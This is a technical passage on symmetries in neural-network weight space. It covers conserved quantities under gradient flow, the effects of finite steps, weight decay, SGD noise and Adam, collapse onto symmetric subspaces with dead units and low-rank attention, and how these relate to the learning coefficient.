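A zero barrier also doesn't measure how flat the basin is. The losses x², 1000x², x⁴ and x¹⁰⁰ are all convex, so none of them has a barrier between any two points. The curvatures of x² and 1000x² differ by a factor of 1000, although both have learning coefficient λ = 1/2. For x⁴ and x¹⁰⁰, λ is 1/4 and 1/100. A large barrier doesn't measure flatness either. The solutions (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) of the two-weight network have a barrier of about 600 between them, and λ is 1/2 at both.

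λ can even change along a line with no barrier, as in the earlier tanh network, where it drops once the silent unit's incoming weight equals the working unit's. Placing two solutions in one basin therefore doesn't guarantee that they have the same effective parameter count.

A barrier of exactly zero shows some degeneracy if both networks reach the lowest possible loss. The loss can't go below its minimum, and without a barrier it can't go above it, so it is constant along the line. This gives one flat direction. If the line doesn't follow a symmetry orbit, the flatness may come from the data or the learned function. Real experiments only approximate this case, because trained networks rarely reach the exact minimum. They also test a single direction in a space that may have millions, while λ depends on how the loss behaves in all of them.

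## How training moves along the flat directions

The loss is the same at every point on an orbit, but the sharpness varies, as it does between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network. It therefore matters where on its orbit a network ends up, which depends on its starting weights and on the optimiser.

### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move with velocity −∇L. Suppose that the loss depends on two weights only through their product ab, and write g for its derivative with respect to that product. Then

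da/dt = −bg, db/dt = −ag.

Under gradient flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2abg, so the imbalance a² − b² stays constant. For the loss (ab − 1)², a network that starts at (2, 1) has a² − b² = 3 and ends at about (1.82, 0.55). Along an orbit, a² grows as b² shrinks, so each value of a² − b² occurs only once on each branch of the hyperbola. The starting weights therefore determine where on the hyperbola training ends.

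The matrix version works in the same way. For a query-key product C = ABᵀ, let M hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of C. Then dA/dt = −MB and dB/dt = −MᵀA, which gives

d(AᵀA)/dt = −(AᵀMB + BᵀMᵀA) = d(BᵀB)/dt.

The matrix AᵀA − BᵀB is therefore constant. It is symmetric, so it contains k(k + 1)/2 independent numbers. For k = 64, that is 2,080 numbers, while the orbit has 4,096 dimensions. The remaining 2,016 directions are rotations of the k-dimensional space between the two matrices. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) explains that an orbit direction (AX, −BXᵀ) is the gradient of a function only when X is symmetric. Rotations have no conserved quantity of their own because they come from antisymmetric X. But gradient flow has no preferred rotation, since rotating the starting weights rotates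 the whole path.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that a single attention head conserves this matrix and the corresponding one for its value and output weights, and that any other conserved quantity is a function of these two. With several heads, each head conserves its own pair of matrices, but nobody has shown that there are no other independent conserved quantities. Adding a skip connection around a layer doesn't change these results. Their analysis leaves out normalisation layers. For a ReLU unit, the conserved quantity is the squared length of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights and bias.

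### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. In the two-weight network, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the conserved quantity to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

The effect is small when training converges smoothly, because g goes to zero. Starting from (2, 1) with η = 0.01, a² − b² shrinks by about 0.2% over the whole run.

In ReLU networks without biases, gradient flow also conserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, shows that each step of gradient descent changes this difference by exactly η² times the difference between the layers' squared gradient norms. In small networks, the total drift grew roughly as η^1.1 to η^1.6. Medeiros explains these exponents as a mixture of two scalings. Over a fixed number of steps, parts of the problem that have barely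 started to converge add drift proportional to η², and those that have converged add drift proportional to η. Marcotte and colleagues trained an image network and a transformer for only 50 steps and found that the drift grew as η², which fits Medeiros's explanation if these networks had barely started to converge.

Large steps have a stronger effect. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, and training often brings networks to this threshold, known as the edge of stability. The weights then oscillate, so g keeps changing sign instead of approaching zero, and a² − b² keeps shrinking.

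Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analyse this for the loss ½(ab − y)², using a model of the averaged path. They prove that the imbalance shrinks for as long as the oscillation lasts. At a solution, the largest eigenvalue is a² + b², so a stable end point must satisfy

|a² − b²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²).

In three runs with y = 1 and learning rates between 0.90 and 0.96, the final imbalance equalled this limit. For η = 0.90 the limit is 0.97, which corresponds to weights of about (1.26, 0.79). The weights move along their orbit only until the loss is flat enough for the step size, so they stop short of perfect balance.

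The same paper finds that, for matrices with k = 2, all three conserved numbers drift. In ReLU networks, the imbalance of a single unit can grow as well as shrink. The explicit formula for ReLU holds only while the oscillation doesn't switch any unit on or off. In the simulated runs, this condition held for fewer than ten steps.

### Exponential decay under weight decay

Weight decay adds −γw to the velocity of the weights. In the two-weight network,

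da/dt = −bg − γa, db/dt = −ag − γb.

The terms in g cancel as before, which leaves

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2γ(a² − b²).

The imbalance therefore decays as e^(−2γt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, the imbalance halves about every 35,000 steps. AᵀA − BᵀB decays at the same rate, so weight decay pulls the weights towards the balanced point of their orbit, where AᵀA = BᵀB.

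In 2020, Kunin and colleagues combined weight decay with finite steps and tested the result on VGG-16, a convolutional image network. For weights w₁ and w₂ that rescale against each other, with gradients g₁ and g₂, they derived

|w₁|² − |w₂|² = e^(−2γt) × (initial value) + η ∫ e^(−2γ(t−τ)) (|g₁|² − |g₂|²) dτ,

where the integral runs from the start of training to time t. Over 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the measured curves matched the formula almost exactly. The formula needs the gradient norms along the way, however, so it explains the imbalance after the fact and can't forecast it from the starting weights. The shift symmetry before a softmax does allow a forecast: the sum of the affected weights decays as e^(−γt), whatever the data.

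Kunin and colleagues also tracked weights that feed into batch normalisation, where only the direction of the weight vector matters. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the vector and so makes it longer. Without weight decay, the vector's length only grew. When weight decay was used, it shrank the vector while the gradient steps lengthened it.

### The point where gradient noise balances

SGD computes each step from a batch of S examples. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the gradient of a single batch usually isn't. If the derivative g has variance V across examples, the factor 1 − η²g² becomes 1 − η²V/S on average. The imbalance a² − b² therefore keeps shrinking after the loss has stopped falling.

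Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this to any symmetry whose velocity is Kw for a symmetric matrix K. For rescaling, K is diagonal, with 1 for the weights that grow and −1 for those that shrink. Gradient flow conserves Q = wᵀKw, and under SGD with weight decay it drifts according to

dQ/dt = −2γQ + (η/S) tr(ΣK),

where Σ is the covariance of the gradients across examples and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For rescaling, tr(ΣK) is the noise in the gradients of the growing weights minus the noise in those of the shrinking weights. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, each orbit has exactly one point where the drift is zero, possibly at infinity, and that the drift leads towards it.

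A short calculation shows why there is only one such point for rescaling without weight decay. Multiplying some weights by eˢ divides their gradients by eˢ, and dividing the other weights by eˢ multiplies their gradients by eˢ. At a minimum, the average squared length of the noisy gradient therefore varies along the orbit as

P e^(−2s) + R e^(2s),

where P and R are the noise in the two groups at s = 0. If both are positive, this sum has a single minimum, where its two terms are equal, and that is where the drift vanishes. SGD drifts along the orbit as if the loss had an extra term equal to η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Kunin and colleagues use the same term, with the full gradient, to correct gradient flow for finite steps.

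This push resembles an entropic force in physics, because it comes from random fluctuations rather than a slope in the loss. Its strength is proportional to η/S, so doubling the batch size S halves it. The push vanishes at a minimum where the network fits every example exactly, because every example's gradient is zero there.

Balanced noise doesn't always mean balanced weights. Consider a linear network with one hidden unit, d inputs and e outputs, in which neither the inputs nor the errors in the labels favour any direction. At the lowest loss, the condition of Ziyin and colleagues becomes

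|incoming weights|² / d = |outgoing weights|² / e.

With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, SGD moves towards a point where the squared length of the incoming weights is ten times that of the outgoing weights, while weight decay alone would make the two lengths equal. This balance point also depends on the distribution of the data, and it can be sharper or flatter than the solution that gradient descent finds from the same start. So SGD noise does not always favour flat minima, even in linear networks.

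Ziyin and colleagues tested the condition by training two-layer linear networks from identical starting weights. SGD reached the predicted balance, while full-batch gradient descent ended more than an order of magnitude away from it. They also trained a two-layer tanh network for 10,000 steps to reproduce 40 inputs, with one target noisier than the rest. The hidden representations matched the linear theory closely under SGD but not under gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent with finite steps also has a balance point in principle, but they found it much harder to reach.

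### Adam treats equivalent networks differently

Adam, a standard optimiser for transformers, divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's typical size. Without the running averages, each update uses only the sign of each gradient component. In the two-weight network, |a| and |b| then change at the same rate, so training conserves |a| − |b| instead of a² − b². Starting from (2, 1), this simplified Adam ends at about (1.62, 0.62), compared with (1.82, 0.55) for gradient flow. For larger matrices and attention layers, Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically and found no quantities that the simplified Adam conserves.

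An optimiser is equivariant under a symmetry if transforming the weights and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming them. Plain gradient descent is equivariant under rotations, but Adam isn't. If the gradient is (3, 4), the simplified Adam takes a step of length √2 at unit learning rate. In rotated coordinates the same gradient can be (5, 0), and the step then has length 1. So two attention heads that differ only by a rotation of their query and key matrices compute the same function at first but can learn different functions under Adam.

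Gradient descent isn't equivariant under every symmetry either. In the two-weight network, the product ab changes at the rate −(a² + b²)g, so it initially changes about 50 times as fast at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Gradient flow still always moves at right angles to the orbit, whereas Adam can also move along it. At (2, 1), the simplified Adam steps in the direction (−1, −1), which is not perpendicular to the orbit direction (2, −1).

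Shirodkar concludes that predictions about training that rely on removing the symmetries do not hold for standard Adam, and proposes a version of Adam that is equivariant by design. The SGD results on where noise balances may also not hold for transformers trained with Adam.

### Which flat directions survive weight decay

For gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding the penalty (γ/2)|w|² to the loss. The penalised loss keeps only the symmetries that preserve the length of the weight vector. Permutations and sign flips preserve it, but ReLU rescalings don't. For a query-key product, a change of basis ξ preserves the total squared length of A and B for all A and B only if ξ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). The orthogonal matrices form a group of dimension k(k − 1)/2, so with k = 64, weight decay reduces the 4,096 flat directions per head to 2,016. The other 2,080 correspond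 to the independent entries of AᵀA − BᵀB, which weight decay drives to zero.

In the two-weight network, the penalised loss is

(ab − 1)² + (γ/2)(a² + b²).

For γ between 0 and 2, the penalty moves the minimisers from the curves of solutions to two points, a = b = ±√(1 − γ/2). The curvature along the former flat direction rises from 0 to 2γ, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1.

With γ = 0.0001, however, the new curvature is only 0.0002, compared with about 4 across the orbit. If we tolerate an increase of 0.01 in the penalised loss, a can range from about 0.07 to 14 along the orbit through the positive minimum. At a tolerance of one millionth, a must stay within about 7% of its best value. An effective parameter count therefore includes this direction only at small tolerances.

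For a full-rank head with d = 768 and k = 64, losing 2,080 flat directions raises the upper bound on λ by 1,040, from 47,104 to 48,144. But the penalty also favours query-key products of low rank, because its smallest value on an orbit is γ times the sum of the product's singular values. By the earlier exact formula for rank-deficient heads, a loss of rank can lower λ by far more than 1,040.

The penalty can also leave the loss without a minimiser. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that this happens with weights that feed into batch normalisation. Shrinking these weights lowers the penalty without changing the function, so the penalised loss keeps falling as they approach zero, where the normalisation breaks down.

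A normal Bayesian prior has the same form as weight decay, but a fixed prior has a different effect. A prior with variance s² adds |w|²/(2s²) once to the total loss over n examples, which is equivalent to weight decay with γ = 1/(ns²). With s = 1, γ is 0.0001 at 10,000 examples and 0.000001 at a million. It shrinks to zero as n grows, which is consistent with the earlier result that such a prior leaves λ unchanged. Weight decay with a fixed γ corresponds to a prior that narrows as n grows, so its penalty is part of the loss whose λ one calculates.

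## Why training can collapse onto symmetric weights

Drift along an orbit changes a network's weights but not its function. Symmetries can still affect which function the network learns, because training can draw the weights towards settings that a symmetry leaves fixed. There, hidden units may be dead or duplicated, or a matrix product may have lost rank, so the network works like a smaller one.

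### Three symmetric subspaces

The symmetries responsible are reflections, which reverse the weights' components in some directions and keep the others:

R = I − 2P.

Here P is the projection onto the reversed directions. The symmetric subspace consists of the weights with Rw = w, or equivalently Pw = 0. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2024) says that a loss has a mirror symmetry if such a map leaves it unchanged. The table gives three examples. The hidden units have 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a bias, and the query and key matrices have 768 rows.

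| Reflection | Weights it leaves fixed | Reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the signs of all weights of a tanh unit | A dead unit, with all its weights zero | 1,025 |
| Swap two units in the same layer | Two identical units | 1,025 |
| Reflect the space between A and B in ABᵀ | A product of lower rank | 1,536 |

Swapping two units reverses the difference between their weight vectors and keeps the sum. For the product ABᵀ, a similar symmetry multiplies both A and B on the right by I − 2nnᵀ, where n is a unit vector in the k-dimensional space between the matrices. This matrix is its own inverse, so ABᵀ doesn't change. Weights that this symmetry leaves unchanged satisfy An = 0 and Bn = 0, which limits the rank of the product to k − 1.

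These subspaces are numerous. A layer of 512 tanh units has 512 subspaces with one dead unit and 130,816 with one identical pair.

### Why gradient steps stay in the subspace

Let ℓ be the loss on any one batch, with ℓ(Rw) = ℓ(w) for all w. Since R is a symmetric matrix, differentiating gives

R∇ℓ(Rw) = ∇ℓ(w).

If w is in the symmetric subspace, then Rw = w and the equation becomes R∇ℓ(w) = ∇ℓ(w). The gradient therefore lies in the subspace too, and so does the next point, w − η∇ℓ(w). The same argument applies at every later step, for any learning rate and any choice of batches. Weight decay only rescales w, and momentum only adds up past gradients, so neither moves w out of the subspace.

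Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that if a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, gradient training keeps them at zero for any activation function σ with σ(0) = 0. This includes functions without the sign-flip symmetry, such as GELU. The gradient with respect to the outgoing weights is proportional to σ(0), and the gradient with respect to the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, so both gradients are zero.

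Adam also keeps dead units dead and identical units identical, provided its running averages match. But it can restore lost rank. Suppose An = 0, n is proportional to (1, −2), and one row of A's gradient is (2, 1), which is perpendicular to n. The simplified Adam uses only the signs, (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to n, so An stops being zero.

Random starting weights lie outside all these subspaces with probability 1, so the proof explains why a collapsed network stays collapsed but not how training moves the weights into a subspace in the first place.

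### How gradient noise shrinks the displacement

Let x be the displacement from the subspace along one reversed direction. The reflection takes x to −x, so the batch loss contains only even powers of x:

ℓ = ℓ₀ + ½hx² + ⋯.

The curvature h varies from batch to batch. One step of SGD changes x to

x′ = (1 − ηh)x.

The noise thus multiplies x instead of adding to it, and it fades as x approaches zero. After T steps,

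log|x_T| = log|x₀| + Σ log|1 − ηhₜ|.

By the law of large numbers, the sum grows like T times the mean of log|1 − ηh|. The displacement therefore shrinks to zero if

E log|1 − ηh| < 0,

even when the mean curvature is negative and pushes outward. Ziyin uses a theorem by which this condition is both necessary and sufficient for collapse along a single direction. It assumes that the other weights move slowly enough for the distribution of h to stay fixed.

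Suppose the factor 1 − ηh is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1.05, so the average displacement grows by 5% per step and is 131 times its starting value after 100 steps. But the mean logarithm of the factor is ½ log(1.5 × 0.6), or about −0.05, so the median displacement falls to 0.005 times its starting value after 100 steps. About 14% of runs have a larger displacement after 100 steps than at the start, and about one in 7,000 do after 1,000 steps. The average grows only because of a few runs with unusually many factors of 1.5, and in a real network these would soon leave the region where the approximation holds.

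In this example, ηh is −0.5 or 0.4. At η = 1, these values are the curvatures themselves. If we keep them fixed and vary η, x collapses for learning rates between 0.5 and about 3.4. Full-batch gradient descent uses only the mean curvature, −0.05, so it moves away from the subspace at every learning rate. Larger minibatches can also prevent collapse. At η = 1, averaging the curvature over two independent examples gives a mean logarithm of −0.002, so x still collapses, but averaging over four gives +0.024, and x grows.

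For small steps, expanding the logarithm gives an approximate condition for collapse:

E[h] + (η/2) E[h²] > 0.

Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a continuous-time model of SGD with learning rate η and batches of S examples. Along a single direction away from the symmetric weights, SGD is attracted back to them if the mean curvature plus ηV/(2S) is positive, where V is the variance of the curvature across examples. SGD can therefore converge to a saddle point or even a local maximum of the training loss.

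A whole unit has many reversed directions, so x becomes a vector and 1 − ηh becomes a random matrix. The exact criterion then depends on the long-run growth rate of a product of these matrices, which is hard to compute. Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this case, and Ziyin approximates the matrix as diagonal.

For a single unit bσ(ax) trained with noisy labels, Chen and colleagues obtain an explicit threshold. With learning rate η and noise amplitude ζ, the dead state attracts if

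σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ².

The right-hand side is the absolute slope of the best-fit line through the origin. For a tanh unit with η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the unit can die if this slope is below 0.05. In simulations, there was a sudden transition at the predicted noise level.

### Fewer independent units in image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used GELU instead of ReLU to avoid ReLU's extra rescaling symmetry. They counted a unit as vanished if the norm of its weights was less than 10% of the largest in the layer, and two units as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of their norms.

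After 100,000 steps, higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Batch size had no consistent effect, although the formula predicts that smaller batches strengthen the attraction to symmetric weights. Real layers evidently differ from the one-dimensional model in ways that affect the collapse.

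In another experiment, the training loss and test accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues then cut the rate to 0.01 at different times. On average over eight runs, later cuts left fewer independent units and led to higher final test accuracy.

Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests why. While the learning rate is high, noise suppresses any pattern in the data whose singular value is below ηζ²/2. After the learning rate drops, the network can learn some of these patterns, but the closer its weights are to the subspace, the longer they take to leave it. At the same exponential rate, a displacement of 10⁻⁸ takes twice as long to grow to about 1 as a displacement of 10⁻⁴. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, this delay reduces overfitting. The image experiments fit this account, but they don't show that collapse caused the better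 accuracy, because a longer period at a high learning rate also changes the network in other ways.

### The pull of weight decay

Weight decay can produce collapse without any noise. Let u be the projection of w onto the symmetric subspace, at distance x. Then

|w|² = |u|² + x²,

so projecting always lowers the penalty (γ/2)|w|². It lowers the penalised loss as a whole if

γ > 2[L(u) − L(w)] / x².

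The mirror symmetry rules out odd powers of x in L(u) − L(w), so the threshold stays finite near the subspace and approaches −h, where h is now the mean curvature. Without the symmetry, L(u) − L(w) could be proportional to x, and the threshold would then go to infinity. If the symmetry reverses several directions, a critical point in the subspace becomes stable to perturbations out of the subspace once γ exceeds minus the smallest curvature along those directions.

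Ziyin also proves a global version for twice-differentiable losses whose Hessian eigenvalues never fall below some number −M. If γ > M, the penalised loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. The reflection of a minimum is also a minimum, so the two must coincide, and the minimum lies in the symmetric subspace. (Ziyin writes the penalty as γ|w|², which halves these thresholds.)

The global assumption is strong. For (ab − 1)², the Hessian at (t, t) has an eigenvalue of 2 − 2t², which decreases without bound as t grows. Ziyin points out that the assumption always holds on a bounded region.

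The threshold depends on the type of subspace. For the loss (ab − c)², the origin becomes stable when γ exceeds 2|c|. With γ = 0.0001, weight decay alone would therefore drive the unit's weights to zero only if |c| is below 0.00005. But if two units already have the same incoming weights and bias, splitting their outgoing weights equally minimizes the penalty for any positive γ.

When noise and weight decay act together, h + γ replaces h in the noise criterion. Ziyin trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and examined a layer of 128 units. With weight decay of 0.001, the units formed groups with strongly correlated activations. Such groups were rare without weight decay. Correlated activations are weaker evidence of collapse than matching weights, because units with different weights can respond similarly to the same images.

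### Low-rank attention

For a matrix product ABᵀ, weight decay on A and B penalizes the product's singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) show in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that the local minima of L(ABᵀ) + (γ/2)(|A|² + |B|²) correspond to those of L(ABᵀ) plus γ times the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ, among products of rank at most k.

In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and half the squared error as its loss, weight decay subtracts γ from each singular value of the target and sets those below γ to zero. With γ = 0.5, the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. If a single matrix replaced the product of the two weight matrices, weight decay would divide all five values by 1.5, and the matrix would keep its full rank.

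Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger weight decay on the attention matrices gave lower ranks, both in language models with 125 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. In Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the query and key weights were close to balanced. This is consistent with a pressure towards low rank, but it doesn't measure how much rank the model lost.

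The effect on performance was small. With weight decay of 0.25 on the feed-forward layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.63 with no decay on the attention matrices, 11.52 with a decay of 0.1, and 11.58 with 0.25. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03. Some pressure towards low rank therefore improved performance, but stronger pressure improved it less.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that, in a more modern training setup, attention matrices stay close to full rank at the usual weight decay of 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the query-key product.

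### The case that collapse harms capacity

A network in a symmetric subspace can't use all its weights. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) proves that training from such a point follows the same path as training a model without the directions that the symmetry reverses. Units that became useless on one task then stay unavailable for the next. Ziyin offers this as an explanation for loss of plasticity, the declining ability of some networks to learn new tasks after training on many earlier ones.

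Ziyin, Xu and Chuang remove the reflections by centring weight decay on a fixed random point w₀:

L(w) + (γ/2)|w − w₀|².

A reflection preserves L but almost certainly not the distance to w₀. If the original loss has countably many reflection symmetries, then under mild conditions the new loss provably has none with probability 1. The parameter-function map keeps all its symmetries, since only the penalty changes. With γ = 0, the method would only shift the starting weights.

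Near the old subspace, the average step becomes

x′ = x − η[(h + γ)x − γx₀],

where x₀ is the component of w₀ along the reversed direction. If h + γ is negative, the small push from x₀ starts an exponential escape. If h + γ is positive, x settles at γx₀/(h + γ). The recommended offset is only 1% of the usual size of starting weights, so in the stable case the formerly dead unit remains almost dead unless the curvature is itself negative. The method therefore mainly helps networks stuck at saddles.

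The clearest result comes from a ResNet18 that used SimCLR to learn image features from CIFAR-100 without labels. The table compares standard training with training in which the symmetries in the final layers are removed. It reports the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features.

| Measure | Standard | Symmetries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero eigenvalues of the features | 70% | 0% |
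| Accuracy from the last layer | 22.2% | 31.7% to 32.5% |
| Accuracy from the layer before the final block | 46.8% | 46.2% to 46.8% |

The fall to 0% is weak evidence on its own that the network recovered useful features, because a small offset can lift eigenvalues just above the cut-off of 10⁻⁵. The gain in accuracy is better evidence. It closes about 40% of the accuracy gap between the last layer and the other layer, so most of that gap has another cause.

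Removing the symmetries also helped when tasks changed over time. On ten versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels, the standard network lost rank and accuracy from task to task, while the modified one kept both. The same happened in a simulated walking task where the friction changed every 5 million steps. When ResNet18 was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 classification, small offsets made no significant difference.

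One control experiment is less convincing than it looks. Ziyin found that SGD reduced the rank of a product WU when the noise was strong, but not of (I + W)(I + U), and attributed the difference to the second product's lack of rotation symmetry. But adding the identity only shifts the weights, so the loss keeps the same symmetry around a shifted centre. Without weight decay, the two versions differ only in their starting points, and the second starts far from any low-rank product.

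Lower-rank weights don't necessarily make a network less adaptable. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* finds that stronger weight decay helps language models adapt to further training, and suggests the lower rank of their attention matrices as a possible reason.

### Dead units under different optimisers

In Shirodkar's 2026 experiment with noisy targets, SGD produced clean dead units at all four noise levels. The weights of these units came closer to zero as the noise grew, as the noise criterion would suggest. Adam mostly produced clean dead units too, but AdamW did not, even at the lowest noise level.

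The two versions of Adam apply weight decay differently, which may explain the contrast. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before normalising it. *Spec2Weights* (2026) points out that a weight with no other gradient then shrinks by about the learning rate η per step, however weak the decay. AdamW multiplies the weight by 1 − ηγ at each step, where γ is the decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, a weight of 0.1 reaches zero in about 100 steps under Adam, while halving it under AdamW takes about 69,000.

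A ReLU unit can also become trapped with non-zero weights if it is inactive on every training example, because its gradients are then zero. *Spec2Weights* shows that such a unit stays inactive under SGD and AdamW, because weight decay shrinks its incoming weights and bias by the same factor. SGD with momentum can push these parameters past zero, which reverses their signs and switches the unit back on. At the usual momentum of 0.9, this requires the learning rate times the weight decay (ηγ) to be above 0.0026, whereas a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005 give only 0.00005.

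Muon, an optimiser for large language models, can stop units from learning in another way. It sets all the singular values of each update matrix to 1. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a matrix with more rows than columns, a unit with a very small gradient still gets a very small update, unless the gradient matrix is poorly conditioned. A unit that contributes little therefore stays that way because its weights barely change.

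Dewulf and colleagues classified units in two public models as dead if both their activations and their share of the updates were very low. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 units were dead, mostly in the early layers. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of 8,192 units (29%) were dead. The same units were dead on web text, mathematics and code. The test doesn't check whether the weights are zero, so these units may not be in a symmetric subspace.

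The optimiser Aurora gives every unit in these matrices an update of the same size and prevented units from dying in experiments. A model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 57.2 on eight benchmarks when trained with Aurora and 56.0 with Muon. But a simpler variant that also eliminated dead units averaged 55.5, so eliminating them doesn't by itself explain Aurora's advantage.

### Collapse and the learning coefficient

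Symmetric subspaces contain many of the points where orbits shrink and λ falls below the symmetry ceiling, such as those where attention heads have unused columns. This is not enough to show that SGD shares a Bayesian learner's preference for solutions with a low λ.

But collapsed weights affect the two processes differently. A dead ReLU unit with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and no bias still adds 384 to λ, or 768 to the effective parameter count, because λ measures the volume of low-loss weights around the solution, including those where the unit is slightly active. SGD can't reach those weights from an exactly dead unit, so all 1,536 of its weights drop out of training.

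The criteria for collapse also depend on quantities that don't affect λ. In the example with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, increasing the batch size from two to four makes x escape from 0 instead of collapsing to it, although the average loss is the same. Also, λ describes the volume around a minimum, but x = 0 is a local maximum along that direction. A Bayesian learner would abandon such a point as data accumulate, whereas the noise criterion doesn't depend on the number of examples.

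These collapse experiments measure independent units, matrix ranks or dead directions, but none compares λ between otherwise similar training runs. Collapse in these measures often accompanies a low λ but doesn't determine it. Ziyin and colleagues propose, in their paper on hierarchical learning, that training settles on a degree of symmetry that matches the complexity of the task. Consistent with this, two vision transformers with 80 million and 300 million parameters showed similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers, but the proposal remains a hypothesis.

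Training can also move away from symmetric weights. When Ziyin and colleagues started a network from very small weights, its units were nearly identical, and the loss fell in steps as pairs of units separated. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies how degeneracy affects SGD on low-dimensional toy losses, and acknowledges that a theory of deep learning based on singular learning theory is still lacking.

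## What is left after the symmetries are removed

All the weight settings on an orbit compute the same function, so we can treat each orbit as a single point. These points form a space called the quotient. For weights in general position, it has D − g dimensions, where D is the number of weights and g is the orbit dimension. The loss can still have flat directions on the quotient, so D − g may not equal the number of parameters a trained network effectively uses.

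One can study the quotient through quantities that are constant on each orbit, one chosen representative per orbit, or a metric that measures distances between orbits. All three approaches work when the query-key product C = ABᵀ has full rank, but have problems when C loses rank.

### The product as an invariant

An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. For an attention head, C is an invariant, and when C has rank k it also identifies the orbit. With d = 768 and k = 64, C has 589,824 entries, six times as many as A and B together. But its rank can't exceed 64, so the possible values of C form a curved surface of 94,208 dimensions, the same as the parameter count after the symmetries are removed.

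This surface is smooth at products of rank k but not at products of lower rank. For d = 2 and k = 1, it consists of the 2-by-2 matrices with c₁₁c₂₂ = c₁₂c₂₁, which form a three-dimensional cone with its tip at the zero matrix. Different orbits can also have the same product C when its rank is below k. For example, if B is zero, C is zero whatever A is.

Working with C alone also discards the volume of weights that produce each product. The learning coefficient λ measures the volume of low-loss weights, so each product must be weighted by that volume. With k = 1 and a target of zero, the formula of Varadarajan and colleagues gives 2λ = d, whereas spreading volume evenly over the cone of possible products gives 2λ = 2d − 1, the cone's dimension. For d = 768, that is 1,535 instead of 768. At a product of full rank, the correct weighting is smooth and positive, so omitting it doesn't change λ.

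### One representative per orbit

If the top k rows of A form an invertible matrix, a change of basis can turn them into the identity matrix. This uses up all k² dimensions of the symmetry and leaves (d − k)k free entries in A and dk in B, again a total of 94,208 for the larger head.

The balanced factorisation doesn't depend on a choice of rows. It starts from the singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Setting

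A = UΣ^(1/2), B = VΣ^(1/2)

gives AᵀA = BᵀB = Σ. If the singular values are all different, only the order and the signs of the columns remain free. If two are equal, we can rotate the corresponding columns into each other, so the representative is no longer unique.

Near a balanced factorisation of rank r < k, Varadarajan and colleagues construct representatives by two successive changes of basis. These remove only r(2k − r) dimensions of the symmetry, because the group GL(k − r) still acts on the unused columns.

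Some orbits have no balanced member. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the orbit of (1, 0) consists of the points (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, and none satisfies a² = b². The balanced factorisation of the same product is the origin, which is a separate orbit. Replacing a trained head's weights with the balanced factorisation of their product can therefore change λ without changing the function. In the earlier head with d = 8, k = 4 and r = 2, it can lower λ from 20 to 19.5.

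### A metric from the network's outputs

A metric assigns a length to every small change in the weights. For shallow networks with one output, Dong and Cheng base this length on how much the outputs change. With n training inputs, the squared length of a change u is

(1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ; w) · u)².

Changes along the orbit have length zero, so the metric depends only on how the weights move from one orbit to another.

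For an attention head, the Fisher matrix plays the same role. Varadarajan and colleagues calculate the squared length of a change δC as

(1/k) E[Var(hᵢᵀ δC hⱼ)],

where hᵢ and hⱼ are token vectors. The variance is over the tokens j to which token i attends, weighted by the attention probabilities. Adding the same number to all of token i's scores doesn't change these probabilities, and it doesn't change the variance either.

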